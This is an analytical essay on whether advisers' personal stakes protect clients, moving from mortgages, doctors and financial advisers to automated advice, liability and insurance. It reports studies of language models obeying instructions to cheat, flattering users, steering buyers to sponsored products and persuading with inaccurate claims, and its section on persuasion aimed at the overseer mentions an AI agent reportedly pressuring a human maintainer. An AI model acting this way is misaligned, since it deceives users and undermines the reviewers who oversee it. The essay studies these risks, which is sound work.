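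The researchers used data on more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans for which borrowers supplied little paperwork, investors had bought more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often within two years, although they should have been very slightly safer. The difference was roughly 50 to 125 extra defaults per 10,000 loans, compared with an average of 500. Sales of fully documented loans jumped similarly at a score of 600, but defaults did not rise significantly. Keys and colleagues think lenders had stopped doing the work that investors could not see, such as finding out whether a borrower's income was likely to last.

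Bubb and Kaufman dispute this explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. Their data also included loans that lenders had kept. Defaults jumped at 620 there too, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. They argue that lenders checked applicants below 620 more carefully because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had told them to. Keys and his colleagues replied that this mixed up two separate markets, one supplying Fannie and Freddie and the other private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, and that the cutoff survived in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down.

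Bubb and Kaufman's argument seems stronger. If lenders were no more likely to sell a loan at 621 than at 619, their stake was the same on both sides of the line and cannot explain the difference in defaults. The cutoff would then be a poor way to measure how selling loans affected lenders' care in checking borrowers, though selling may still have had an effect. Their account also suggests that a large buyer could make lenders more careful without giving them a stake, by setting a clear standard and checking whether they followed it. Lawmakers had already acted on the theory about stakes by requiring firms to keep 5% of the risk.

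### What doctors choose for themselves

Patients often ask doctors what they would do in their place, which invites the doctors to imagine having the same stake in the outcome. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher surveyed American primary care doctors to see whether imagining themselves as the patient changes which treatment they choose, in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves* (2011).

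One scenario, described by MJA InSight+ (2011), gave doctors a choice of two treatments for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With one, another 4% survived with complications and 16% died within two years. With the other, nobody had complications but more patients died. *When the doctor is a patient* (Khan, 2011) reports the results from the 242 doctors who replied. For themselves, 37.8% chose the deadlier treatment, but only 24.5% recommended it to a patient.

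If the only difference between the treatments is that the 4% who would survive with complications die under the deadlier one, choosing it makes sense only for someone who would rather die than live with those complications. Some people would, so neither choice is a mistake. But a patient who would much rather live might be worse off with a doctor who recommended what she would choose for herself. Ubel told American Medical News (2011) that he sometimes expects doctors' recommendations to be "more dispassionate and objective and therefore better" than their choices for themselves. Both choices were hypothetical, and fewer than half of the doctors returned the questionnaire.

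Doctors sometimes choose more treatment for themselves than they recommend to patients, and sometimes less. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7% of the doctors would have accepted for themselves an intensive drug treatment with a 1% chance of benefit, and 3% would have recommended it. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* cites an Israeli study in which more than two thirds of doctors would refuse a feeding tube for themselves if they had advanced dementia, although many believed that tubes prevent pneumonia and pressure sores. The paper suggests that doctors feel pressure from families, employers and social norms when they treat a patient, but not when they choose for themselves.

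*A cross-sectional survey of pharmacists to understand their personal preference* cites a finding from real treatment that women doctors were 10% less likely than other women to have a caesarean. The doctors may be better at questioning a surgeon's advice. If so, their knowledge protected them, since every woman giving birth has the same bodily stake in the decision.

### Financial advisers who took their own advice

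An adviser who puts his own savings into the funds he recommends comes close to sharing his clients' fate. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers typically did this and that their clients did not benefit from it.

One study used the trading records of 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commissions and had no fiduciary duty. Their own funds charged slightly more than their clients' funds, 2.43% a year compared with 2.36%, so they were not selling clients expensive funds while privately buying cheap ones. Clients held 1.5% of their money in index funds and advisers held 1.2%. Both groups tended to buy funds that had recently done well. After fees, both earned about 3% a year less than a passive portfolio with similar risk. Over 20 years, that gap would leave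 an investor with little more than half as much money as the passive portfolio.

Linnainmaa and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the advisers bought bad funds as a sales tactic, so that they could truthfully tell clients they owned them. Several hundred advisers kept their accounts after leaving the industry and went on buying the same kinds of fund, even though they had nobody left to persuade. Advisers also bought some funds that they did not sell to clients, and these were even more expensive. The advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

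Clients followed the advice. When an adviser died or retired and his clients moved to a new one, their purchases soon began to match the new adviser's own.

The advisers' stake gave them a reason to choose the funds they thought best, but they were wrong about which funds those were, and a larger stake would not have corrected them. People in the mortgage business made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a study of mid-level managers in securitised finance, who bought property for themselves during the housing boom of the mid-2000s, so they presumably believed in the loans they were packaging.

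The stake also did not filter out the advisers who cost their clients the most. An adviser who loses 3% a year to fees and poor choices does not go bankrupt, and in a rising market his savings still grow. Advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than the others.

Asking an expert what he buys for himself is still useful if he knows the right answer. Another study that Linnainmaa and colleagues cite found that pharmacists and chefs are less likely than other people to pay extra for national brands. A pharmacist can read on the packet that two painkillers contain the same ingredient, but an investment adviser can't check a strategy so easily, because a bad one can beat the market for years. A client can see from the adviser's own purchases that he is sincere, and may easily take this as a sign that he is right.

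Linnainmaa and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts of interest may harm clients. Other advisers may knowingly sell bad products, and a firm could profit from hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive ones. The advisers in this study also received commissions on their own purchases, which made their mistakes cheaper. But a fiduciary duty would have done little to help their clients, because these advisers already treated clients' money much like their own.

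### Telling the client about the conflict

Regulators often let advisers keep a conflict of interest as long as they disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this approach in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers saw a jar of coins only briefly, from a distance, and guessed the value of the coins with help from advisers who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

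Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more from high guesses suggested about $20 if their conflict was secret and about $24 if the volunteers knew about it. Volunteers who knew distrusted the conflicted advisers, but not enough to cancel out the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than they would have if nobody had told them.

An adviser might exaggerate more after disclosure because he expects the client to discount what he says. He might also feel less guilty about exaggerating, because he thinks a client who has been warned fairly can look after himself.

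The advisers in this game were strangers who would never see the volunteers again, so they had no reputation or licence to protect. They also could not avoid the conflict of interest. In later experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could decline the conflict, and more did so when they would have had to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do more to make advisers avoid conflicts, when they can, than to help clients correct for them.

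### Professionals who protect by refusing

A *gatekeeper* is a professional whose cooperation a wrongdoer needs and who can prevent harm by refusing it. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the idea in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A company cannot easily sell shares to the public without an auditor to approve its accounts and lawyers to prepare the documents. A salesperson can similarly prevent harm by refusing to sell a pensioner something she does not need.

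Gatekeepers appeal to lawmakers because they are often easier to deter than the wrongdoer. Suppose a fraud would earn its promoter $10 million and the accountant who approves it a $50,000 fee, with a 10% chance of discovery. Deterring the promoter would take a penalty of more than $100 million, which he probably could not pay, while a little more than $500,000 would deter the accountant.

This works only if the gatekeeper can detect the fraud at a reasonable cost and the promoter cannot just go to another one. If 90% of accountants would refuse and the promoter can ask ten of them, he has a 65% chance of finding one who agrees. If he also needs a lawyer and can ask ten who are equally strict, his chance falls to 42%. Gatekeepers therefore protect the public best when a scheme needs several of them, or when each one learns which others have already refused.

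An overseer's stake may also differ from his firm's. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the firm collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. The fees weren't worth that risk to the firm as a whole, but the partner in charge of the Enron account depended on Enron far more than his colleagues did, and refusing to approve its accounts could have ended his career at Andersen.

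Nobody knows how much harm gatekeepers prevent, because many refusals leave no record. For example, a client may ask his lawyer whether he can leave a debt out of a document, and drop the idea when the lawyer says no. No court or regulator hears of it. The public hears mostly about the professionals who agreed to such requests, so a list of scandals makes gatekeepers look worse than they are. The lack of a record also lets a profession claim credit for refusals that never happened.

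Researchers can get around this by making improper requests themselves. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for other people. International standards require such firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. Mentioning the legal penalties did not make them more likely to ask. Some firms did insist on the documents, but a criminal they turned away could usually have tried another firm.

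### What the adviser stands to gain

The premise that human advisers lose something when they mislead people is true, but the loss is easy to overstate. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers who commit misconduct often keep their jobs or find new ones in the industry. Whether the loss restrains an adviser depends on what he gains by misleading people, and the four premises leave out that gain.

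A fee that rises with the client's gain aligns the adviser's interests with the client's, but only weakly if the percentage is small, as with the estate agents. A commission on a particular product gives the adviser a reason to recommend it even when it is wrong for the client. A fixed salary removes that temptation but gives the adviser little reason to make an effort. A penalty for dishonesty protects the client if the dishonesty is likely to be discovered. A penalty for any bad result is riskier, because it encourages the doctor in the earlier example to order a scan that does the patient more harm than good.

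Losing a human adviser therefore makes a client less safe only where the restraints on him were stronger than the temptations. Suppose the adviser with the $2,000 commission values his career at $500,000, and a bad sale has a 1 in 500 chance of ending it. His expected loss from the sale is $1,000, half the commission, so if he is honest anyway, his conscience is the reason. A client who loses him loses any refusals his conscience would have produced. But if he had no conscience, she would be safer with an adviser that had no career to lose and no commission to earn.

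## What changes when advice and persuasion are automated

A client who replaces a human adviser with a chatbot may lose someone who would have refused to cheat her. How much she loses depends on how often people refuse and whether the chatbot would refuse too. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested both in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) by giving people and AI systems the same instructions to lie for money.

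### Who refuses an order to cheat

In the main task used by Köbis and colleagues, a person sees ten rolls of a die and reports each number, earning 1 cent for a one and up to 6 cents for a six. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report the rolls for them. Another 975 people then acted as agents, as did GPT-4 and, later, three other language models. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. In a similar experiment, the writers had to declare their earnings from a sorting task on a tax return, and 35% of the declared income went to the Red Cross.

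Across the two tasks, the human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Nobody threatened the human agents with a fine or the loss of a licence, so conscience is the most likely reason so many refused. They gave up very little by refusing, though, and employees who might lose their jobs for refusing could be more obedient.

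An employer can also get around a refusal by asking someone else or by choosing staff who are unlikely to refuse. When Köbis and colleagues showed participants the past reports of several agents, the participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine.

Some ways of instructing a machine make it easier for people to ignore their conscience. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine a rule for each number, about 50% when they picked example data for it to learn from, and only about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. Participants who turned the dial towards profit didn't have to write down that they wanted a lie. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines and people to cheat about equally often in the die game, but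 asked machines slightly more often in the tax game.

Delegating to a machine does not always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation in a game where a group must pay to avert a shared loss. It also cites an experiment in which people dividing money chose the human agents who gave the least away.

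Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the language models refuse. They added one of three messages to either the operator's background instructions or the end of the user's request: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting die rolls. Every message, in either position, made GPT-4 mostly honest in the die game. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the user's request, and a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add it there. In the tax game, any message at the end of the user's request made most of the models mostly honest.

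All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers of the newer models put more weight on pleasing users than on caution. If so, later models could be better or worse, depending on what their developers rewarded. The experiment costs little to run, so researchers could repeat it whenever a company releases a new model.

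### Persuaders who were paid to win

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared human persuaders with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants took an online quiz and earned money for right answers. On each question, a partner tried to persuade them to choose either the right answer or the wrong one. Human partners earned money when they succeeded.

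Participants who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When a partner argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, it fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human. On these figures, Claude would improve overall accuracy only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time.

Claude's persuasive advantage over humans shrank by about one percentage point per question. People who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed its advice less afterwards, but people with human partners did not react this way. This offers some protection in a quiz, but someone who gets bad pension advice may not find out for decades. DeepSeek v3, another language model, was about as persuasive as the humans overall but better at misleading people.

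Researchers can check the facts a persuader uses, even though political opinions have no correct answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one simply told to persuade. Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, and sent the reply with the highest score. Using information about the individual user added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect.

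The more persuasive arrangements tended to produce less accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o used the fact-heavy approach, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive arrangements, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, six or seven of them inaccurate (about 30%). An average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

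The falsehoods seem to have been a side effect, because explicitly telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A developer could therefore train a chatbot to win arguments and unintentionally make it say more false things. Conscience might stop a human persuader from knowingly telling a lie, but these falsehoods arose without anyone having to decide to lie.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

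That study had no human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between people and language models across the studies it combined, although models did better in conversations than with single messages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders.

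Researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. Their written conversations moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters. The AI wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

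Another experiment compared an AI with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI clearly raised more, but the estimate that it raised more than three times as much is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

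The effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation may therefore do little lasting damage, but many people talk to the same chatbot every day.

Neither contest between people and machines tested what happens when a human persuader has something to lose by lying. The quiz paid people to mislead their partners, and the debaters' prizes depended on changing minds. Donating a few pence to a children's charity is also not an obvious harm. A more worrying finding for safety is that participants in the 2026 study could hardly tell which persuaders had made false claims, and felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

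Persuading many people used to require many persuaders, any of whom could refuse. For example, a campaign of a million dishonest 14-minute conversations would take about 130 people working full-time for a year. If each has a 2% chance of exposing the campaign, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them does. If five people can run it with AI, the chance falls to about 10%. However, Köbis and colleagues point out that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than instructions to a person. That evidence helps only if somebody outside the campaign can see it.

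### Flattery and advertising

An adviser can also mislead by telling a client what she wants to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. The company said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more.

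A developer who trains a chatbot on such ratings in effect rewards it for flattery. Human advisers may flatter clients too, because flattered clients are more likely to come back. The threat of a penalty for bad advice would have little effect on either if clients enjoy the advice and don't complain.

Advertising creates a conflict of interest closer to the one human advisers face when they earn commissions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, invited 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. The last column below shows how well participants identified the promoted books, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

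| How sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without revealing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

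The small drop with labels could have been due to chance. Telling people about the bias did little to protect them, as when advisers in the coin-jar experiment had to disclose a conflict of interest.

The participants may not have lost much. The sponsored books were no worse on average, and people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept their book instead of taking $1 about as often as the others. After they learned about the promotion, the share who wanted to keep the book fell by about 5 percentage points. The harm could be greater outside the experiment, because a real advertiser might pay most to promote a product that few people would otherwise choose.

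Users can sometimes remove the bias themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a short request eliminated the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the products were harmful. But users have to suspect a bias before they try to remove it, and fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to a persuasive chatbot without a warning reported noticing any bias.

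An assistant can favour a product even if nobody pays the assistant's owner. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested recommendations for skincare products and found that authoritative marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, could get a product recommended over a well-known brand. The language had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars in customer ratings. A pharmacist might recognise the evidence as invented, but more because of what they know than because they have a licence to lose.

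Whether assistants should carry advertising depends partly on how else they could be funded. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a company that can earn money from subscriptions and advertising. A better assistant's advertisements are more valuable because it understands what the user needs, but users also lose more when advertising distorts its service. According to the article, US Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and proposed banning chatbot advertising to minors.

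### Whether people check the advice

False or biased advice does less harm if people check it. They might check less when the chatbot carries the name of their bank, hospital or employer, because they assume that someone there has approved the answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found few direct studies of such chatbots. Most related experiments record whether people followed a wrong answer, but not whether they doubted it or tried to check it. It is therefore unclear how much the organisation's name affects checking.

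The review is more useful on warnings. In one randomised trial, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources reduced reliance on wrong ones, probably because they made checking easier. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail also helped. One of the reviewers works for a consultancy, but the conclusion hardly favours companies that want to rely on a disclaimer alone.

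Raising the stake would be a poor remedy here, because the person receiving the advice already has a lot to lose if it is wrong.

### The case for an adviser with nothing to lose

Supporters of automated advice can accept all this evidence and still prefer the machine. It has no income of its own to protect, so it has no personal reason to sell an expensive fund or order an unnecessary scan. A developer could also correct a chatbot's mistaken advice about fees for every client at once, whereas the Canadian financial advisers who believed in costly funds kept buying them for years.

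A machine is also much easier to test than a human adviser. If an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 realistic questions about pensions and finds no answer that favours a sponsor, the true rate of such answers is probably below 1 in 1,000. She can also ask each question again with only the sponsor's name changed and see whether the advice changes. A human adviser would remember the earlier question, and might need years to see 3,000 clients.

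The auditor still has to test the advice as people use it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary sources. Salvi and colleagues point out that a sponsor's influence may also be difficult to find without access to the system's instructions and logs.

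Developers can train a model to refuse dishonest instructions, and this refusal could be more dependable than conscience because it does not weaken when the user offers a bonus or threatens dismissal. Human agents in the cheating experiments still carried out at least a quarter of the most dishonest instructions, so a model that refused nine out of ten would do better. The refusal would also apply in every copy of the model. A crooked promoter can go from one accountant to another, but he would have fewer options if all the widely used models refused him.

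One advantage of conscience over this kind of training is that it can cover situations nobody listed in advance. The newer models in the die game responded well to a ban on one specific lie but poorly to a general reminder about honesty, whereas many of the human agents refused without any reminder. Better training might close that gap.

The other advantage is that an employer can dismiss an employee but cannot rewrite her conscience. A developer can remove a refusal from its own model, and anyone can retrain a published model. In the 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small published model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by adding their system for choosing replies. They warn that people with modest resources could use such methods to avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

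Finally, many people who ask a chatbot for advice had no human adviser to begin with. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer does not lose the protection of a professional's conscience by asking a chatbot about her tenancy. She may gain a great deal if the answer is right, as the quiz takers did when Claude argued for the truth. The medical trial shows that this gain is not automatic, but it would be unreasonable to compare the chatbot with a good lawyer she could not have hired.

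### Who chooses the objective

Both sides can agree that a machine has no stake of its own. They mostly disagree about whose objective it will serve. In the e-book experiment, some chatbots were told to persuade people to choose sponsored books, while others only listed those books first. Both groups used the same models and interface, but the share of people choosing sponsored books was more than twice as high with the chatbots told to persuade. The company that runs an assistant decides which instruction it receives.

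Human advisers follow their firm's wishes less closely than a reliable chatbot would. Suppose a firm tells its advisers to promote an overpriced fund, and a third of them quietly ignore the order. Their clients avoid the harm. Now suppose the firm tells its advisers to put clients first, but a third keep selling the fund because it pays them a commission, and their clients suffer. A chatbot that reliably follows instructions would mislead every client in the first case and none in the second.

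Replacing people with machines therefore matters most where the firm's objective conflicts with the client's interest. Automation may help a good firm serve its clients better by removing its less scrupulous advisers, but it also removes the employees who would have disobeyed a bad firm. The firm's choice will depend partly on what bad advice would cost it, including any liability.

A user might avoid the conflict by running an assistant that answers only to her, but somebody would still have to decide what serving her means. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) considers an adviser that tries to follow the user's own values, which may change or contradict each other. If in January she wanted to save for retirement but by June she would rather travel, the adviser has to decide which wish to honour. A flattering chatbot would probably endorse whichever plan she mentioned last.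 The article recommends that the adviser reason through such conflicts with her instead of settling them for her.

### Persuasion aimed at the overseer

The person in the loop can also be the target of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI system with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit it. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a human maintainer, who refused.

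The quiz gives a rough idea of what persuasion could do to a reviewer. Suppose a machine makes 100 wrong decisions, and a reviewer working alone catches 70, roughly the accuracy of people who took the quiz without a partner. If the machine argues for each decision as effectively as Claude argued for wrong answers, he catches only 55 and misses 45 instead of 30. The quiz takers were misled even though they earned money for right answers. A larger stake might make a reviewer read the arguments more carefully, but he could still believe them.

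Long arguments also take longer to check. The unrestricted AI in the contest with the debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers limited its speed and length. At one minute per claim, a reviewer would need about 37 minutes to check the longer conversation. An employer could limit the AI to a short statement with links to its evidence, but even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached debate champion.

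A reviewer who never saw the machine's arguments would miss the good ones, and quiz takers were right much more often when Claude argued for the right answer. The reviewer could instead examine the evidence and record a decision before seeing them. If he then changes his mind, a second reviewer who has seen only the evidence could decide. This takes more time, so it makes most sense for decisions that could do serious harm.

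## Moving the stake to firms, insurers and named professionals

The last untested premise in the argument against automated advice is that the firm behind the machine has too little to lose to replace the adviser's own stake. When a machine harms a customer, somebody often does pay, whether the deployer, its insurer, a professional who answers for the service, or a lender who has kept part of the risk. This makes customers safer only if whoever pays could have prevented the harm and expects to pay enough to make prevention worthwhile.

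### What Air Canada had to pay

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's real policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt brought a claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, with a screenshot of the chat as evidence.

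In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied that it was liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

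Air Canada was the right party to pay, since it could correct the chatbot and Moffatt could not. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning gives deployers little chance of escaping liability by blaming the software. However, a bill of C$812 is too small to make an airline pay people to check a chatbot's answers, and few customers would keep a screenshot and pursue a refund for more than a year.

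### When being sued costs less than checking

Courts in the United States sometimes decide what counts as reasonable care with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies it to AI. A firm is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss.

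Suppose a firm's software answers customers' questions about their pensions. A real check by a qualified person costs $10. It would prevent a serious mistake in 1 in 200 cases, and each mistake costs the customer $5,000. The check therefore prevents $25 of harm on average, so by Hand's formula the firm is negligent if it skips the check.

The firm, however, pays only the customers who notice the mistake, make a claim and win. If q is the share who do, the firm's expected liability per case is q × P × L. With q at 10%, that is $2.50, a quarter of the cost of checking. Over a million cases, the firm can spend $10 million on checks, or it can pay $2.5 million to 500 customers and leave another 4,500 with $22.5 million in losses. If each successful claim also cost the firm $10,000 in legal fees and lost business, its expected cost would rise to $7.50 a case, which is still cheaper than checking.

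Here q takes the place of s, the deployer's share of the extra harm, in the earlier test of whether removing a reviewer is efficient. Ignoring those extra costs, more than 40% of the harmed customers would have to recover their losses before the check paid for itself. If only 0.2% claimed, the reported share of patients who appealed UnitedHealth's denials, the expected liability would be at most 5 cents. A court could make up for the missing claims by awarding each successful claimant ten times the loss, but courts normally award the loss itself.

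Liability works better when checking is cheap. If the firm can identify the riskiest tenth of cases, and these contain half the mistakes, checking only those costs an average of $1 a case and cuts its expected liability by $1.25, so the firm would check them without any new law.

Htin thinks AI also makes the formula hard to apply, because nobody can say what B is. If a hospital buys a tool that finds tumours no doctor can see, a doctor has no way to verify the result. That is a good reason not to blame the doctor, but a weaker reason to excuse the hospital, which could have tested the tool on old scans with known outcomes. Htin's remedy is to presume negligence when an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer can prove that it followed a recognised safety standard. This would raise q, since customers would no longer have to find the fault themselves. It would also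 excuse a developer that completed the standard's paperwork but missed an obvious danger, so the remedy depends heavily on how good the standard is.

### A safe product can still be disloyal

A human professional owes a client both care, which means doing the work competently, and loyalty, which means putting the client first. The law firm ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) warns that replacing the professional with software could leave the client relying on product liability law instead. That law deals with products that are dangerous or do not work as designed, so it may not cover a chatbot designed to steer savers towards its owner's expensive funds.

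Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, covers software and helps victims who cannot work out how a complex system harmed them. It compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data but not for purely financial loss, so Moffatt would have got nothing under it.

A firm could keep the duty of loyalty in place by employing a human adviser to supervise the machine. ZwillGen imagines one adviser nominally supervising 10,000 accounts. If she works 1,800 hours a year, she has just under 11 minutes a year for each account. If the software makes 50 decisions a year on each account, she has about 13 seconds per decision, which is too little time to exercise the loyalty she owes every client.

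ZwillGen's more promising proposal is to place the duty on whoever controls the system's objective. American pension law has a similar rule. A company with discretion over a pension plan's money owes loyalty to the plan's members, even if it has never dealt with them. A similar rule for AI would cover a developer who trained an AI adviser to favour certain products. A regulator would still have to find out what the developer had trained it to do, so ZwillGen also suggests compulsory disclosure of what a system is optimised for. A written objective is easier to inspect than a human adviser's motives, so in this respect a machine might be held to loyalty more strictly than a person.

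### What insurance adds

An insurer may know more about the risk than the deployer does, because it sees claims from many firms. Htin argues that it can spot patterns of failure that a single firm would miss or hide. He also expects premiums to encourage safety, because a firm will adopt a safety measure that costs less than its premium, though the relevant comparison is between the measure's cost and the resulting reduction in the premium.

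The pension firm's insurer expects to pay $2.50 a case and might charge $3. If the insurer lowers the premium for firms that check the riskiest tenth of cases, the $1 check is still worthwhile. If it charges every firm the same $3, the check saves the firm nothing, and the firm may drop a check it would have made without insurance. No sensible insurer will raise the premium to $10 to make the firm check everything, because the insurer, like the firm before it, pays only the customers who claim. Insurance therefore cannot make up for a stake that was already too small.

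Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion moves the financial stake back to the deployer. That should make a wealthy firm more careful, but people harmed by a deployer with no money would go uncompensated.

The exclusions make sense from the insurer's side. Car crashes mostly happen one at a time, so an insurer can predict next year's total quite well. But if 10,000 firms use the same model, one bad update could produce 10,000 claims in a week.

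Utah is testing an arrangement that relies partly on insurance. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions there for about 190 common medicines, charging $4 and with no doctor approving each renewal. Politico reported that the company had malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Whether this gives anyone a reason to be careful depends on terms such as the limit, the excess and whether the premium rises after a mistake. The company wants to do without a doctor because even two minutes of a doctor's time, at $150 an hour, would cost $5, more than the fee. The stronger safeguard may be the rule that doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could work alone, because that review tests the system whatever the insurance terms.

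### A solicitor who answers for the machine

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The regulator said that named solicitors would be accountable for everything the system produced. The firm must also carry insurance like any other law firm, and the client has to approve each step.

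A solicitor who can lose his licence over a machine's letters has a reason to read them. The firm's co-founder, Philip Young, planned to check every document at first and move to sampling as the business grew. Suppose the firm sends 10,000 letters, 1 in 100 contains a mistake, and he reads a random 500. He will find about 5 of the letters with mistakes, and the other 95 or so will go out uncorrected. The chance that he finds none is less than 1%, so he will almost certainly learn that something is wrong and can fix the system. Sampling therefore protects future clients well but does very little for people whose letters he didn't read.

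The regulator also relied on a restriction that stops Garfield's system from proposing case law, which removes the opportunity for invented citations. This restriction does not depend on anyone's stake, and it was probably the more valuable condition, given how many lawyers have signed invented citations with their own licences at risk.

### A senior manager who answers for the bank

In British finance, the named person is much further from the individual case. Since 2016, rules have required each important area of a bank's business to have a senior manager who answers for it, and regulators extended these rules to most other financial firms in 2019. If something goes wrong, a regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

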